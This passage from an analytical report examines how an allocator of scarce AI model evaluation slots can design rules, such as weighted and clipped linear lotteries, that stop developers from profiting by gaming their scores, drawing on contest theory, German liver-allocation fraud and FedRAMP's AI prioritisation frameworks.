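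|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| 5 | $1.6 million | $8 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| 10 | $0.9 million | $9 million | $1 million | $10 million |

In the Tullock contest, each contestant spends less as more enter, but the total waste grows. An allocator that sees only modest gaming by each developer could therefore underestimate the total waste.

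Both models assume that the contestants are identical, know how many rivals they have and what the slot is worth, choose at the same time, and care only about their average monetary gain. The all-pay contest is closer to a strict cutoff on an accurate score, while the Tullock contest better fits a panel of judges whom spending can sway but not control. Some real developers would refuse to cheat, so the totals show how bad the waste could get and are not forecasts.

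The developers in the running example start from different scores, but they can still waste most of what the slots are worth. Suppose that scores cannot exceed 100 and that the allocator breaks ties by drawing lots. In one stable outcome, A, B, C, D and E all pay to reach 100. Each then has a 60% chance of a slot, and that chance is worth $6 million. Reaching 100 costs A $2 million and E $5.2 million, so all five gain. F stays out because joining them would cost it $5.6 million, and its chance in a six-way tie would be worth only $5 million.

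The five developers spend a total of $19.2 million on slots worth $30 million. The allocator can no longer tell them apart, so it chooses at random among developers whose true scores range from 74 to 90. A would have gained $10 million if everyone had been honest but now gains $4 million on average. A games only to defend itself. It would be safe if D bought just five points and E bought seven, but not if the other developers all score 100.

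### Queues as rankings by speed

A first-come queue is also a ranking, with the time of application as the score, so it does not avoid these problems. If there are three slots, the third application gets one and the fourth does not, even if it arrives only a minute later.

Speed is usually easy to fake, because a developer can apply before its model is ready for testing, or submit a nearly blank placeholder and fill in the details later. Suppose a placeholder takes $5,000 of staff time and raises the chance of getting a slot worth $10 million by one percentage point. That increase is worth $100,000, so every developer gains by filing one, perhaps for each model it might release that year. An evaluator with four free weeks may then find that the developer at the front of the queue has no finished model to test.

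The allocator could instead give slots to the first developers that are ready to host an evaluator. This would rule out blank applications but give developers a reason to rush. A developer might freeze its model early and skip some of its own safety testing, or move safety staff onto the paperwork. If it keeps changing the model after the evaluation, the results may not apply to the version it releases.

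The allocator can remove the reward for speed by opening an application window and treating all applications received during it as simultaneous. It can also require working access before a developer joins the queue. The allocator still needs some way to choose among the applicants, because a window solves only the timing problem.

### Falsified data on German liver waiting lists

In December 2006, Germany began allocating livers by MELD score, which is calculated from blood tests and estimates how urgently a patient needs a transplant. In 2012 the public learned that some of the doctors who supplied the data for this ranking had falsified it in a few cases to move patients up the waiting list, according to *Evaluation of underidentification of potential organ donors in German hospitals*.

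Patients already needed high scores. *Experience Since MELD Implementation* reports that the average score at transplant in one centre rose from 16.3 to 22.4 in the year after the change. By September 2010, the German average for standard allocations was 34. The new system was designed to favour sicker patients, so these higher scores aren't evidence of widespread fraud. But a doctor who wanted to help a moderately ill patient now had to inflate the score by more.

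Organ donation also fell. The timing casts doubt on earlier work, cited by Perez-Richet and Skreta, that attributes a drop of 20% to 40% to the scandal. *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival* reports a steady fall from 15.5 deceased donors per million people in 2010 to 9.3 in 2017, a 40% drop that began before the scandal broke. Ritschl, in *Organ shortage, patient survival and waiting list mortality*, instead reports a stable rate of around 14 until 2011, then a fall to 10.4 in 2015, or about 26%. Both declines are within the range attributed to the scandal, so that range may include losses with other causes.

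Surveys also found that public support for donation stayed high, and the number of Germans with donor cards almost doubled in a decade, according to *Evaluation of underidentification of potential organ donors in German hospitals*. But people can approve of donation in a survey and still refuse when a relative dies, so the scandal may have reduced donations anyway. The case is strong evidence that trained professionals will falsify a score when enough depends on it, but much weaker evidence about how much a scandal reduces participation.

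### FedRAMP's fast lane for AI services

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for reviewing the security of cloud services, is a closer parallel because AI companies compete for its reviewers' attention. The reviewers check whether a service protects government data, not whether the AI model is safe.

FedRAMP's draft *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (January 2024) proposed moving some AI services near the front of the review queue. It allowed for three services each in chat, coding tools and image generation. To qualify, a service would need a score high enough for the top quarter of a public benchmark's leaderboard. The provider would choose the benchmark and report its own result.

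The draft would have combined a strict cutoff with an invitation to report selectively. It listed seven benchmarks for chat services. If a service had a 25% chance of passing each one, and the results were independent, it would have an 87% chance of passing at least one. Results on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so the true chance would be lower, but still above 25%.

FedRAMP's final framework, released in June 2024, dropped the benchmarks. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, explains in *Making access to AI a priority* (2024) that providers would instead submit model cards describing a model's intended uses and limitations. Nextgov's *FedRAMP unveils new framework for prioritizing emerging tech* (2024) attributes the change partly to a lack of sufficient benchmarks and does not mention gaming.

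FedRAMP then ranked services by demand. Under the *Emerging Technologies Prioritization Criteria and Guidance* (2024), a service earned one point for each federal agency that already used it or was willing to sponsor it, half a point for each approved cloud product that relied on it (up to four products), and a quarter of a point for each potential customer (up to eight). A service needed three points and at least one current customer to qualify. If too many qualified, those with the most demand went first. GSA initially expected to prioritise up to twelve services.

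A provider with one real customer could therefore reach the threshold by listing eight potential ones, and answering an agency's request for information was enough to list that agency. FedRAMP made padding harder by counting each agency only once and reserving the right to contact the people named. Still, a provider with 2.75 points had a strong reason to find one more potential customer, whether or not the interest was real.

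Little evidence remains of how providers responded. FedRAMP began with a fixed application window and later accepted applications at any time. FedRAMP's AI-focused framework ended in early 2025, when President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it, as FedScoop's *Trump administration scraps AI-focused framework for FedRAMP* (2025) reported.

In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) introduced a fast lane for conversational AI that used five pass-or-fail requirements instead of points. A service needed business features such as single sign-on, guarantees about customer data, and a place on a government purchasing schedule. It also needed either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. The provider had to be able to meet FedRAMP's security requirements within two months. The lane had no deadline and no stated limit on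 places, so one provider's success did not shut out another. But a provider with interest from four large agencies still had a good reason to look for a fifth.

The two-month requirement shows how hard it is to judge readiness in advance. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the list, planned to finish by early November, but FedRAMP's public marketplace dates the product's certification to 9 January 2026. A government shutdown that autumn may explain some of the delay. FedScoop (2025) reported that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, was the second company to receive priority, and FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* lists that service as certified on 1 February.

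FedRAMP's most useful change may have been to shorten the ordinary queue. More than 100 services had been waiting for a final assessment, its director said in Federal News Network's *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (2026). At the end of 2024, fewer than 20 of FedRAMP's more than 80 staff worked on assessments. It moved almost everyone onto them and cleared the backlog in six months, and the average review time fell from a year to under 30 days. These are the director's own figures. Demand for reviews has continued, and nearly 100 products had begun the new certification process by November 2026, according to Will (2026) in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

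A shorter queue makes gaming less profitable even if the allocation rule stays the same. Suppose each month of waiting costs a provider $0.5 million in lost sales. Skipping a year-long queue is then worth $6 million, and cutting the queue to a month reduces that to $0.5 million. AI evaluators would struggle to shorten their queues quickly because they need specialised staff and the developer's cooperation, but any time they save on administration would help.

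### When a strict cutoff is still right

A strict cutoff is safe if every developer below it would have to spend more on gaming the score to reach it than a slot is worth. D needs five more points to get a slot worth $10 million, so gaming would have to cost more than $2 million a point, ten times the figure in the example. A score based on a thorough outside inspection might be that hard to fake, but a public benchmark almost certainly isn't. Checks and penalties can also raise the cost of gaming enough to make a steep rule safe.

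A cutoff can also deter gaming when gaming is cheap, if the scores on either side of the cutoff are far apart. Suppose the third-ranked developer scored 80 and the fourth scored 25. The fourth would need 56 more points to overtake the third, which would cost $11.2 million at the original price, so it would lose money by gaming. The allocator should verify such a gap before relying on it, because the leaders may have gamed their scores.

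Preventing all gaming also has a drawback, because the allocator must give some slots to developers it considers lower priorities. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that accepting this drawback makes more sense when the score is a poor guide to who should get the prize, or when the allocator cares more about the harm that gaming does to applicants and others. An allocator whose score tracks risk closely might reasonably accept some gaming in exchange for a rule under which the chance of a slot rises more steeply with the score.

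The allocator can reserve a slot for a clearly urgent case and use a lottery for the close ones. For example, if an evaluator has confirmed that an unreleased model is far better than its rivals at breaking into computer systems, the allocator should examine that model first. None of the developers in the running example has such a clear lead, since D could overtake even A for $3 million.

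## Weighting a lottery by score

A partial lottery lets the allocator use some of the information in a ranking while making each extra point of score worth less. Some designs do this much better than others, and the one that research funders use most still gives developers strong reasons to game the ranking.

In the formulas below, *n* developers compete for *K* slots. The running example has *n* = 10 and *K* = 3, and the test is still whether a point adds more than two percentage points to a developer's chance *p*.

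### Drawing some of the slots

The simplest lottery is a uniform draw, which gives every developer the chance

*p* = *K*/*n*.

In the running example, each developer has a 30% chance of being chosen, whatever its score. The developers chosen have an average true score of 69.4, compared with 84.7 for an honest top three.

An allocator that wants to favour high scorers can mix the draw with a ranking. Suppose it generates a random number at the start of each round. With probability λ it draws all the slots uniformly, and otherwise it gives them to the top *K*. Over many rounds, the uniform draw allocates a share λ of the slots. A developer's chance is

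*p* = λ*K*/*n* + (1 − λ) × (1 if it ranks in the top *K*, 0 if not).

The first term does not depend on the score, so any move adds only 1 − λ times as much to a developer's chance of a slot as it would under a strict cutoff, but costs the same. D's five points cost $1 million and are worth $10 million × (1 − λ), so D keeps gaming until λ reaches 0.9. At that value, A has a 37% chance of a slot and J has 27%, so the ranking has little effect on who gets one.

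Even this may not be enough, because the mixture leaves a jump at the cutoff. An extra point changes a developer's chance of getting a slot only there, where it raises that chance by 1 − λ. A developer one point short of the cutoff would still game its score unless λ were at least 0.98.

The allocator could instead rank developers for a fixed number of slots and fill the rest by lottery among the remaining developers, but this leaves a strong incentive to game the ranking. If the allocator ranks for one slot and draws two, A gets the ranked slot and each of the other nine developers has a two-in-nine chance. B can take the ranked slot by buying seven points for $1.4 million. This raises its chance from 22% to 100%, for an expected gain of $6.4 million after the cost of the points. Drawing two-thirds of the slots at random therefore cuts the jump in chance at the ranking cutoff by less than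 a quarter.

### Accept, draw or reject

A three-tier rule accepts everyone above a high threshold, rejects everyone below a low one, and holds a draw in between. If *a* developers are in the top tier and *m* are in the middle, then

*p* = 1 in the top tier, (*K* − *a*)/*m* in the middle, and 0 at the bottom.

Suppose the top tier starts at 85 and the middle tier covers 70 to 84. The allocator gives A a slot outright, and B to F enter a draw for the other two, with a 40% chance each. An extra point within a tier doesn't change a developer's chance, but moving up a tier raises it sharply. G, at 68, can enter the draw by buying two points for $0.4 million. Six developers then share two slots, so G's chance rises from zero to one in three, which is worth $3.3 million. If B instead buys the one point it needs to reach 85, it pays $0.2 million to raise its chance from 40% to 100%, which is worth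 $6 million. C to F then compete for one slot, and their chances drop from 40% to 25% each.

G would gain even more by skipping the draw. It can reach 85 by buying 17 points for $3.4 million, which leaves it $6.6 million ahead. As under a strict cutoff, every developer without a guaranteed slot, including J, can profit by gaming if the others stay honest.

Research funders have used lotteries of this kind since 2013, when New Zealand's Health Research Council introduced one. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) describes the three-tier rule as the most common design. Funders often justify it by saying that it spares their panels from arguing over proposals of nearly equal quality. This is a good reason to use a lottery, but it has little to do with gaming. Applicants near a threshold can still gain a lot from a slightly higher score.

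### Drawing where scores are too close to call

The Swiss National Science Foundation sets its tiers according to how uncertain its quality estimates are. It estimates a range of plausible quality for each proposal, then sets a provisional funding line at the estimate for the lowest-ranked proposal it could afford. It funds proposals whose whole range lies above the line, rejects those whose whole range lies below it, and enters the rest in a lottery with equal odds.

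Under this rule, funding more grants can lower some applicants' chances. Using data from the foundation's 2020 round, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, found that funding 90 grants instead of 89 would have cut some applicants' chances from 75% to 52%. This can happen because moving the line down by one proposal may make it touch many more ranges, adding more applicants to the draw than grants.

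Their alternative, MERIT, looks only at which ranges overlap. If one proposal's range lies entirely above another's, MERIT treats it as better. If the ranges overlap, either proposal could be better. MERIT considers every ranking σ that fits these comparisons and chooses the chances that do best under the least favourable one:

maximise over *p* the minimum over σ of Σ *p*ᵢ × (1 if σ puts *i* in the top *K*, 0 if not).

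The sum is the number of true top-*K* proposals the funder can expect to select. MERIT also guarantees that the funder never selects a proposal while rejecting one that is clearly better. In simulations based on a standard model of reviewer error, it did about as well as the Swiss rule. In worst-case tests, it selected up to 19 percentage points more of the top proposals.

MERIT still has jumps, because two ranges either overlap or they don't. Suppose each score in the running example has a margin of 2.8 points on either side, so that ranges overlap when two scores are less than 5.6 points apart. A and B are certain to be in the top three. Either C or D could be third, so MERIT gives each a 50% chance of the last slot. E's range lies just below C's, so E has no chance. If E buys one more point for $0.2 million, its range overlaps C's, and C, D and E each have a one-in-three chance, which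 is worth $3.3 million to E.

Goldberg and colleagues also prove that a funder with a complete probability model of its reviews never needs a lottery, because for any set of reviews some fixed choice has the highest expected value and randomising cannot improve on it. Uncertainty about quality is therefore a weaker argument for a lottery than it first appears. But the proof assumes that the allocation rule does not affect the process that produces the reviews. When developers game their scores in response to the rule, even an allocator that knows exactly how those scores arose could do better with a lottery.

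### Tickets by rank and softmax weights

Another way to avoid one large jump is to replace it with many small ones. The allocator can give the bottom developer one ticket, the next developer two, and so on up to *n* tickets for the leader. If chances are proportional to tickets, a developer ranked *r* has the chance

*p* = *K* × (*n* + 1 − *r*) / [*n*(*n* + 1)/2].

The running example has 55 tickets. A has ten tickets and a 55% chance of a slot, D has seven and a 38% chance, and J has one and a 5% chance. (Pulling tickets from a hat and removing each winner would give slightly more equal chances.) An extra point raises a developer's chance only if it takes the developer past a rival, and then by 3/55, or about 5.5 percentage points. D would need five extra points to pass C, so it would pay $1 million for an expected gain of $0.55 million.

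This comes close to removing the incentive to game. Only F can still profit, by about $90,000, because E's and D's scores are so close together that F can pass both with five points. A ticket rule rewards a developer for the number of rivals it passes, however small the gaps between them, so it works badly when many developers have similar scores. Developers may also try to collect extra tickets by entering more than once, which the allocator has to prevent when it runs the draw.

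Softmax weights depend on the scores themselves. For a single slot, the chance of developer *i* with score *s*ᵢ is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ/τ),

where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over all developers. The number τ, known as the temperature, controls how much scores matter. A very high temperature gives almost a uniform draw, and a very low one gives almost a strict cutoff. An extra point adds about *p*(1 − *p*)/τ to a developer's chance. To fill several slots, the allocator draws a winner, removes it, and draws again among the rest.

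Under softmax, a developer's chance of getting a slot rises smoothly with its score. Goldberg and colleagues show that an extra point never adds more than 1/(*e*τ) to that chance, where τ is the temperature and *e* is about 2.72, no matter how many slots there are or how the other developers score. At a temperature of 18.4, this limit is just under two percentage points, so no developer in the running example would gain by gaming. In the draw for the first slot, A has a 24% chance, D 11% and J under 2%.

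### The clipped linear lottery

A clipped linear lottery also removes the jumps, but it follows a straight line. Goldberg and colleagues took the formula from earlier work in machine learning and on fair selection, and propose it for partial lotteries. The allocator multiplies every score by a slope *w*, adds the same number *b* to each result, and replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1:

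*p*ᵢ = min(1, max(0, *w* × *s*ᵢ + *b*)).

The allocator chooses *w*. It then has to find the value of *b* that makes the chances add up to the number of slots.

Their example has four candidates and two places, with scores between 0 and 1 and a slope of 2. Suppose the two middle candidates score 0.4 and 0.7. Doubling these scores and adding *b* = −0.6 gives chances of 0.2 and 0.8. The same calculation gives a result below 0 for the lowest candidate, so its chance is 0, and a result of 1 or more for the highest, so its chance is 1. The four chances add up to 2, the number of places, so −0.6 is the right value of *b*.

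For the running example, take a slope of 0.02, so that a point adds at most two percentage points. If nobody's chance needed clipping, *b* would be −1.088. But that would give I and J negative chances, so the allocator sets both to zero and solves again for the other eight, which gives *b* = −1.135. The chances are then:

| Developer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
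| True score | 90 | 84 | 80 | 76 | 74 | 72 | 68 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Chance of a slot | 66.5% | 54.5% | 46.5% | 38.5% | 34.5% | 30.5% | 22.5% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |

If D buys one more point of score, its chance of a slot rises by 1.75 percentage points. The gain is less than the full two percentage points because the chances must still add up to three slots, so *b* falls slightly and the seven other developers in the draw lose 0.25 percentage points each. The extra point costs D $200,000 and is worth $175,000. Five points would cost $1 million and be worth $875,000.

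An increase in one developer's score never raises *b*, so no developer can gain more than two percentage points per point bought, whatever the others do. Under a strict cutoff, by contrast, A had to game in self-defence once its rivals did. How steep the slope may be when gaming costs vary or are uncertain is a separate question.

The next table compares the designs. The middle column shows the results if everyone is honest. The last column shows the most that any one developer could gain by gaming if the others stayed honest.

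| Rule | Average true score of those chosen | Largest gain from gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Strict cutoff | 84.7 | $9.0 million (D) |
| Three tiers | 81.5 | $6.6 million (G) |
| Clipped linear, slope 0.02 | 79.6 | None |
| Softmax, temperature 18.4 | 77 | None |
| Tickets by rank | 76.8 | $0.1 million (F) |
| One slot ranked, two drawn | 74.7 | $6.4 million (B) |
| Mixture with λ = 0.9 | 70.9 | None |
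| Uniform draw | 69.4 | None |

Among the rules that remove any gain from gaming, the clipped linear lottery favors high scorers the most. It keeps about two-thirds of the advantage that a strict cutoff with honest scores has over a uniform draw, while the mixture keeps a tenth. The exact figures depend on these ten scores, but the mixture will usually do badly because it makes the ranking matter less for everyone to shrink a single jump in the chance of selection.

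### Smoothness and regret

Goldberg and colleagues designed the clipped linear lottery to keep small changes in reviews from causing large changes in applicants' chances. They call a rule *L*-smooth if, for any two sets of review scores *X* and *X*′,

Σ |*p*ᵢ(*X*) − *p*ᵢ(*X*′)| ≤ *L* × Σ |*X*ᵢⱼ − *X*′ᵢⱼ|,

where *X*ᵢⱼ is the score that reviewer *j* gave to candidate *i*. The left side adds up the changes in everyone's chances, and the right side is *L* times the total change in the reviews. A strict cutoff is not smooth for any finite *L*, because an arbitrarily small change can move a candidate's chance from 0 to 1.

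The total on the left counts both losses and gains. Since the number of slots is fixed, one developer's gain is matched by the others' losses, so that gain is at most half the total. With one score per developer, a clipped linear lottery with slope *w* is therefore 2*w*-smooth. In the running example, changing one score by one point changes all developers' chances by at most four percentage points in total, and a developer whose score rises gains at most two of those.

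Smoothness has a cost, which they measure as regret. This is the total score of the top *K* candidates minus the total that the lottery selects on average. For the clipped linear lottery,

regret ≤ *K*(1 − *K*/*n*) / (4*w*).

Halving the slope doubles this limit. In the running example, the limit is 26 points across the three slots. The actual regret is lower, at 15 points or about five per slot, because these scores are not the worst case.

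When the score is the average of a candidate's reviews, they also prove that no other rule can do much better at the same level of smoothness. Unless the rule has to be very flat, its worst-case regret must be at least 1 − *K*/*n* times the clipped linear rule's limit. With three slots for ten developers (*K* = 3, *n* = 10), that fraction is 70%, so another rule could lower the limit by at most 30%.

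Softmax has a weaker guarantee than clipped linear because its regret limit grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For ten developers and three slots, the limit is almost five times the clipped linear limit at the same guaranteed smoothness. The actual difference in the running example is much smaller, with about 23 points of regret for softmax and 15 for clipped linear. Softmax also had higher regret at every level of smoothness that Goldberg and colleagues tried on real peer review data. But it gives every developer some chance of a slot, which an allocator might want if it doubts its own low scores.

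They then tested how unstable the existing lotteries are, using reviews of papers accepted at the machine learning conferences ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2024 and of grant proposals to the Swiss NSF. For each dataset, they simulated selecting 10% of the candidates, then searched for the one-point change to a single review that would most disrupt the result. The table shows the largest change in any candidate's chance of selection, in percentage points.

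| Reviews | Candidates | MERIT | Swiss NSF rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 3,710 | 31 | 53 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 4,034 | 32 | 63 |
| Swiss NSF | 353 | 47 | 92 |

One review point could thus change a candidate's chance by more than 30 percentage points under either method, and under the Swiss rule it could almost decide the outcome. These are the worst cases that a deliberate search could find, and most one-point changes would presumably matter less. The worst cases still matter to an allocator worried about gaming, because developers will also search for the most valuable point. Results also varied with the share of candidates selected. When Goldberg and colleagues selected a third instead, the largest change under MERIT was 0.1 percentage points on the ICLR data but 85 on the NeurIPS data.

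The paper studies stability and does not model applicants who change their scores on purpose. Its limit on how far chances can move still applies to them, because the formula works the same way whether or not a score change was deliberate. The regret results are less secure because they compare the lottery with choosing the applicants with the highest review scores, who may be the wrong developers if scores have been gamed. The paper also does not address how much regret an allocator should accept to prevent a given amount of gaming.

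### How lotteries affect wasted effort

Economists have modelled how lotteries change behaviour in contests where applicants choose how much effort to make. In *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021), a school sets the chance of admission for each rank, and applicants who differ in skill but find effort equally hard compete for places. In equilibrium, effort raises scores without changing anyone's chance of admission. Adding randomness reduces the pressure on applicants but leaves the school worse off.

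In that model, the school loses partly because scores fall, since it values the effort that goes into raising them. An allocator has no reason to value gaming, so it would lose only by choosing lower-ranked developers. Liu and colleagues also find that randomness can narrow the gap in admissions between groups with unequal resources. This would help small developers if large ones can game the ranking more easily.

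*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2018) applies contest theory to research grants. In its model, scientists with better ideas can write strong proposals more easily, but time spent writing is mostly lost to research. If reviewers judge perfectly, everyone whose idea is good enough to win writes an equally strong proposal, just strong enough to deter the best of those left out. As the number of grants falls towards one, the value of the time wasted approaches the full value of the research, so science gains almost nothing from the competition.

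Gross and Bergstrom then consider a lottery among a larger group of qualifying proposals. If 15% of applicants can receive grants and 45% qualify for the draw, each qualifying applicant has a one-in-three chance and is willing to put in only a third as much effort as for a guaranteed grant. The value of the research minus the waste, per grant, depends on how many qualify rather than how many win, so it is the same as in a competition that funds 45% of applicants outright. However, the funder supports weaker projects on average. A lottery with three equal tiers, whose chances are in the ratio 3:2:1, falls between a single-tier lottery and a strict competition in both waste and average project value.

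The saving comes from letting weaker applicants qualify. With perfect reviewers, the waste per grant is at most what the grant is worth to the weakest applicant who qualifies. A larger pool includes applicants with less valuable ideas, so this limit falls. If all applicants were identical, as in the all-pay contest, the limit would not fall, and a larger pool would save nothing unless everyone qualified. A draw among the top six developers therefore doesn't necessarily stop gaming. Each of the six has a 50% chance of a slot, so G can gain $4 million by paying $1 million for the five points it needs to push F out.

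Gross and Bergstrom chose their numbers for illustration and knew of no data comparing competitions with partial lotteries. They cite a case from Australia, where researchers spent more time on their applications after a medical research funder halved the length of its form in 2014. This fits the prediction that effort depends on what applicants can win and how many can win it, and suggests that an allocator won't reduce gaming by simplifying its forms.

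One model of research funding separates the value of the research from private rewards such as promotion. Private rewards make scientists put more effort into proposals without changing who wins, and can make a funding programme a net loss for science. Much of an evaluation slot's value to a developer is also private, since a better reputation helps the developer more than the public.

A lottery can leave every contestant better off. Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions*, study exams in which a student's rank determines which college she attends. They consider pooling a range of ranks, so that everyone in it has an equal chance at the colleges the group would otherwise have attended. Students near the bottom of the pool gain a chance at better colleges. Those near the top can expect a worse college but no longer have to study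 so hard to stay ahead. Pooling a single range benefits everyone if and only if it benefits the top-ranked student in that range.

Pooling a range of scores, so that everyone within it is treated equally, is more likely to help applicants when the range contains many strong students, because they would otherwise compete fiercely with one another. Using Turkish admissions data, Krishna and colleagues estimate that pooling the lowest 63% of scores would raise applicants' welfare by about 32%. Participants in a laboratory version of the admissions contest mostly behaved as the model predicted. The model assumes that students agree on which colleges are best, can choose their exam performance exactly, and gain nothing from studying except a better rank. The last assumption is questionable for education but describes gaming well.

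The running example shows why to check the top contestant first. When A to E all paid to raise their scores to 100 under the strict cutoff, they were left with average gains of $4.0, $2.8, $2.0, $1.2 and $0.8 million, and the other five developers got nothing. A uniform draw would give every developer a chance worth $3 million. Everyone would be better off except A, which would lose $1 million and would probably oppose the change.

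The clipped linear lottery avoids this problem. A's 66.5% chance is worth $6.65 million, compared with the $4 million it could expect under the strict cutoff, where it would have to spend money to defend its position. B to H are also better off, and I and J still get nothing. The comparison assumes one possible outcome of the spending contest, and A would do better under a strict cutoff if everyone were honest. But if the leading developers expect their rivals to game the ranking, they have good reason to prefer the lottery.

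## Capping what a higher score can gain

The allocator must still choose a slope for the clipped linear lottery. A slope of 0.02 worked in the running example because every developer paid the same $0.2 million for every point. In practice, the cost per point varies by developer and with how far the developer moves its score, so the allocator needs a more general limit on how much a developer can gain from a higher score.

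### The gaming-proof condition

The starting point is the gaming-proof condition from Perez-Richet and Skreta, under which no move from a true score *t* to another score *s* can pay:

*p*(*s*) − *p*(*t*) ≤ *c*(*t*, *s*) / *V*.

The right side is the gaming cost measured in slots. If a move costs $1 million, or a tenth of a slot's value, it must not raise a developer's chance of getting a slot by more than ten percentage points. The condition has to hold for every pair of scores, because a developer can profit from gaming if even one pair violates it.

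How hard this is to check depends on how costs grow. Suppose the cost, *C*(*d*), depends only on the distance *d* between the two scores. If *C* is convex, meaning each point costs at least as much as the one before, small moves cost the least per point, so a rule that makes small moves unprofitable also makes large ones unprofitable.

If later points are cheaper (*C* is concave), a rule can make every small increase in score unprofitable but leave a large one profitable. For example, if raising a score by *d* points costs $15 million × *d*/(*d* + 20), the first point costs about $0.71 million and ten points cost $5 million. With a slope of seven percentage points, one point is worth $0.7 million, slightly less than it costs. Ten points are worth $7 million, so a developer that buys all ten at once makes $2 million.

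### A straight line or an S-shape

Perez-Richet and Skreta then look for the best rule that meets the condition. In their model, the allocator gains more from giving a slot to a developer with a higher true score, and benefits only if that score is above some threshold. Without gaming, the best rule would be a strict cutoff at that threshold. The best gaming-proof rule comes as close to this cutoff as gaming costs allow.

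Their first theorem covers convex costs. Wherever the chance of a slot is rising, its slope should be

*p*′(*t*) = *C*′(0) / *V*,

where *C*′(0) is the cost per point of the first small amount of gaming. This is the same at every score, so the rule is a straight line between its lowest and highest chances. In the running example it gives 0.2/10, or 0.02.

The theorem also holds when the cost of gaming varies with the true score. If gaming costs $0.3 million a point for a developer with a true score of 50 but $0.1 million for a stronger one at 90, the slope should fall from three percentage points to one over that range.

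If *C*′(0) is zero, meaning that the first points are almost free, no gaming-proof rule can favour high scores. This happens when costs rise with the square of the distance, as they do for the hypothetical hired teams, where each point cost $25,000 more than the last. An allocator that insisted on no gaming would then have to assign slots by a uniform draw.

It would do better to tolerate a little gaming. On that cost curve, a slope of 0.02 makes a point worth up to $200,000, so a developer would buy about eight points for $800,000. With a slope of 0.005, the developer would buy only two points for $50,000.

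The second theorem covers concave costs, where large moves are relatively cheap. It pairs each score below the threshold with one above it, working outwards. If scores are evenly spread and the value of a slot rises steadily with the score, the two scores in a pair are equally far from the threshold. The best rule makes the condition hold exactly for each pair:

*p*(upper score) − *p*(lower score) = *C*(distance between them) / *V*.

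The slope at either score is *C*′(distance between them)/*V*. Because each additional point is easier to gain than the last, the slope is steepest at the threshold, where the distance is zero, and flattens on both sides, producing an S-shape.

Perez-Richet and Skreta prove this by treating gaming as a shipping problem. If two towns sell the same good, their prices cannot differ by more than the cost of shipping it between them, because otherwise someone could profit by buying it in one town and selling it in the other. Here, the chances of getting a slot correspond to prices, and gaming costs correspond to shipping costs.

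With the concave cost used above, a threshold of 70 and scores spread evenly from 40 to 100, the chances would be:

| True score | 50 | 60 | 65 | 68 | 70 | 72 | 75 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped rule | 0% | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Straight line | 0% | 25% | 37.5% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 62.5% | 75% | 100% |

Both rules are gaming-proof, but the S-shape raises the chances of every developer between 70 and 90 and lowers them for every developer between 50 and 70. An allocator that used a straight line here would lose accuracy for no benefit. But to use the S-shape safely, it has to know the cost of large moves as well as small ones, so the hired teams would have to attempt some large ones.

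Gaming may also have a setup cost, such as the cost of building a set of training examples that resemble the test. Perez-Richet and Skreta's *Online Appendix* (2026) shows that the best rule can then include a jump in the chance of a slot at the threshold, equal to the setup cost measured in slots. With a setup cost of $1 million in the running example, the allocator could add a jump of ten percentage points between D and C. C's chance would rise to 52.8%, D's would fall to 34.8%, and the chosen developers' average true score would rise from 79.6 to 80.5.

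The rule can include only one such jump, because a developer could cross two for a single setup cost. A developer that already has the training examples has no setup cost, so the jump does not deter it.

### When the number of slots is fixed

Both theorems first assume there are enough slots for everyone. Perez-Richet and Skreta then limit the supply by raising the value a developer must offer to be worth a slot, until the number of slots given out matches the number available. With linear costs, this moves the line to the right without changing its slope. Adjusting *b* has the same effect in the clipped linear lottery.

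Their model has so many applicants that one score has no effect on the others' chances. With ten developers it does. Suppose *m* developers have chances strictly between 0 and 1. When one of them gains a point, its result rises by the slope *w*, and *b* has to fall by *w*/*m* to keep the total at three slots. As long as nobody enters or leaves the draw, the developer's own gain is therefore

*w* × (1 − 1/*m*).

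With eight developers in the draw, this is why an extra point gained D only 1.75 percentage points instead of two.

The allocator could use this margin to raise the slope to about 0.0229, so that an extra point would add exactly two percentage points. This would raise the average true score from 79.6 to 80.2. But if all ten developers had scores close enough to be in the draw, an extra point would add 2.06 percentage points, and gaming would become worthwhile. The margin is probably more useful as protection against a small error in the cost estimate.

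Goldberg and colleagues describe an earlier result that supports the straight line when there are few applicants. Suppose the difference between any two candidates' chances of selection may not exceed *w* times the difference between their scores. For any given set of scores, no rule within this limit can select a higher total score than the clipped linear lottery. In the running example, 79.6 is therefore the best possible average when the slope is limited to 0.02.

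This limit compares two developers, while the gaming-proof condition compares one developer's chances at two scores. The two comparisons can give slightly different results. C's chance is eight percentage points higher than D's, but D would gain only seven percentage points by raising its score four points to match C's.

### What honesty costs

The average true score of those chosen is 79.6 under the lottery, compared with 80.8 in the spending race that took A through E to 100. The lottery therefore gives up about 1.2 points per slot but saves $19.2 million in gaming, which raises the developers' total gain from $10.8 million to $30 million. A strict cutoff would average 84.7 with honest scores, but the allocator can't get honest scores under a strict cutoff.

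Perez-Richet and Skreta make a similar comparison for concave costs, between the gaming-proof rule and the rule that selects best when gaming is allowed. The second rule leaves some developers indifferent between honesty and gaming, and it works only if the deserving ones choose to game and the undeserving ones don't. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that developers are at least as well off under the gaming-proof rule, whatever their scores.

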